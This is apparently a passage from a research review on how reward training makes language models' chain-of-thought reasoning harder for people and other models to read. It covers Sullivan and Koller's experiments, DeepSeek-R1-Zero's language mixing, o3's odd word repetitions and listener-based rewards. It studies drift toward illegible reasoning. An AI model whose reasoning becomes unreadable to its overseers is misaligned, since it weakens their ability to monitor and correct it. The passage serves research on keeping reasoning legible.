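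The table shows the difference in readability between the two kinds of training, measured as the area between the two curves. Negative numbers mean the reward-trained model's reasoning was harder to follow.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first or last answer | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Accuracy after training with the reward | 23% | 12% | 79% |
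| Readability difference, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Readability difference, versions with similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Difference when other runs of the same kind are the readers | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

After answering, the base models went on to invent and solve further problems, and the program scored only the last answer. About two thirds of Qwen's gain from the reward came from learning to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma could solve few of the problems beforehand and had to learn more. They were the only models whose reasoning became harder to follow than that of their supervised counterparts.

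For the last row, the readers were the other four runs with the same base model and the same kind of training. For both Llama and Gemma, the reward-trained runs understood each other less well than the supervised runs did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. Wang and colleagues' speakers had a similar but much worse problem with held-out listeners.

The models used the reasoning they wrote. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a reward-trained Qwen model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length for another problem, the probability of its original answer fell by about 0.9. For Gemma, it fell by 0.3 to 0.5.

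The readability results have other possible explanations. The supervised runs all learned from the same human solutions, so they share a style that other models can easily follow, while the reward-trained runs share only their starting point. The test did not include the untrained models, so the gap could be partly due to supervised training making the reasoning clearer. The reward-trained Llama also got more than three quarters of the problems wrong, and an answer is harder to guess when the reasoning behind it is confused.

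The drift was mild. One Llama run wrote "2 - 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25, and called the price of grooming a dog "the total cost of the dog". A person can follow both. Sullivan and Koller note that their models are too small to reproduce the illegible reasoning of some frontier models. They did not test Theorem 3.

### What a partial reasoning text reveals

Asking a reader to guess the answer from part of the reasoning can measure copying rather than understanding. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven reasoning models fixed roles as writers or readers and showed the readers longer and longer parts of each text. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, a reader that had to answer at once was mostly copying. In 94.5% of the cases where the writer was right and the reader eventually succeeded, the reader became correct only after the text had stated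 the answer.

When the reader could continue the reasoning, however, its first correct answer came before the text stated the answer in 88% of such cases. Sullivan and Koller's readers could reason briefly, so their test lies somewhere between these two conditions. A text that states its result early and then repeats it would score well on such a test even if its earlier steps were unreadable.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, ran a larger test with about 84,000 reasoning texts from 12 openly available models. Two weaker models, with 3.8 billion and one billion parameters, tried to solve the problem by continuing each partial text. Texts from more accurate reasoning models tended to help the weaker models less (correlation −0.39). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but its texts ranked 11th of 12 in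 how much they helped the weaker models.

That correlation is weak, and a model can be both accurate and helpful to weaker models. Kimi K2 Thinking was the third most accurate model, at 70%, and its texts helped the weaker models most. Its texts were also among the longest, and longer texts tended to help more (correlation 0.68). The ranking stayed similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only the parts before the answer first appeared, so copying the answer does not explain it. The 12 models differ in size, data and training, so the comparison cannot show that higher accuracy causes less helpful reasoning. It also measures help to small models, which may differ from readability for people.

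### Reasoning in larger models

The best-known case of a model's text drifting under a reward for answers is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained it from a base model, without any supervised training first, by rewarding correct answers and reasoning placed between the right markers. Accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

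Training included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, but every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. Over 10,400 steps, the penalty could slow the model's drift but not keep it near its starting point.

DeepSeek began training DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a similar drop. Models that could mix English and Chinese solved more problems on a mathematics test than the same models did when their output was restricted to one language. The restriction therefore removed something useful, but a bilingual person can still read mixed text. Sullivan and Koller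 doubt whether mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

The evidence that models write outright gibberish is weaker than it first appeared. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose reported in 2025 that several reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing these passages lowers accuracy considerably. The LessWrong post *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the test of DeepSeek-R1 using Jose's code but a different hosting company. Each run collected three responses to each of 100 science questions, and GPT-4o rated how hard the reasoning was to read.

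| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses rated 7 or above | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

On the new host, the same model wrote readable reasoning and answered more questions correctly. In the original data, 71% of the responses with the least legible reasoning were wrong. The gibberish therefore probably came from a fault in how the first host ran the model. In the comments, Jose accepted this criticism of the R1 results but still found some evidence that models use illegible text.

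Some reasoning that looks like a new language is only abbreviated English. *The unintelligibility is ours* examines DeepSeek V3.2, whose training penalised long reasoning. Late in a long solution, the model drops verbs and abbreviates animal names, writing "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish". These abbreviations save letters but not tokens, since "Dog" and "Fish" take one token each while "Dg" and "Fs" take two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The post concludes that the model was imitating the way people write notes. BPE helps readability here because it has made common words single tokens, so an ordinary word is often already the way to express its meaning that takes the fewest tokens.

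OpenAI's models are the main exception. Commenters on that post quote o3, an earlier reasoning model, writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One commenter, who had worked on a study of o3, reported that the repeated words came mostly from later safety training, while training that rewarded outcomes had gradually changed what some words meant. Another replied that many other developers' models, including some more capable than o3, write much clearer reasoning. Both observations are hard to interpret because developers rarely disclose whether they also trained the reasoning to be readable.

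### Adding a separate listener

The three theorems mostly carry over to a speaker with a separate listener. In a reference game, a cap on drift would force the speaker to keep sending some vague descriptions, such as "the red shape", because people sometimes use them.

A separate listener that stays fixed also makes it easier to bound the reward lost by requiring readable messages, which is the difference between the highest reward for any message and the highest for a readable one. Since log L(t|u) cannot exceed zero, this loss is at most −log L(t|u) for the best readable message u. If the listener gives the target a probability of 0.98 after "the red circle", an unreadable code can raise the reward by at most 0.02. The possible gain is larger for a natural language autoencoder, because its readable texts leave 20% to 40% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

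In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reasoning model, the speaker, with a fixed 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as its listener. The program cut the speaker's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, and the listener had to finish it. The speaker earned 1 if the listener reached the correct answer and 0.1 if the speaker's own answer was correct.

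When training rewarded only the speaker's answer, the listener's success fell late in training while the speaker's accuracy stayed stable. Adding a reward for the listener's success prevented this fall without lowering accuracy. The speaker's average accuracy was 77.0% on a test of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 76.2% for training on answers alone, and 92.0% on GSM8K, compared with 89.4%. The listener added about 7% to the compute for each training step.

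The benefit depended on the models. When Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Llama speaker and a Llama listener, average accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 50.0% for training on answers alone. When they took the most common of 64 answers, training with the listener scored higher, at 63.4% against 59.8%. A Qwen speaker reached 74.0% with a Llama listener and 76.2% without a listener. A listener from another developer is less likely to share the speaker's habits, so training with one might make the reasoning clearer to others while lowering accuracy somewhat. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the main comparison of how well others could continue the reasoning used the same Qwen listener that had supplied the reward.
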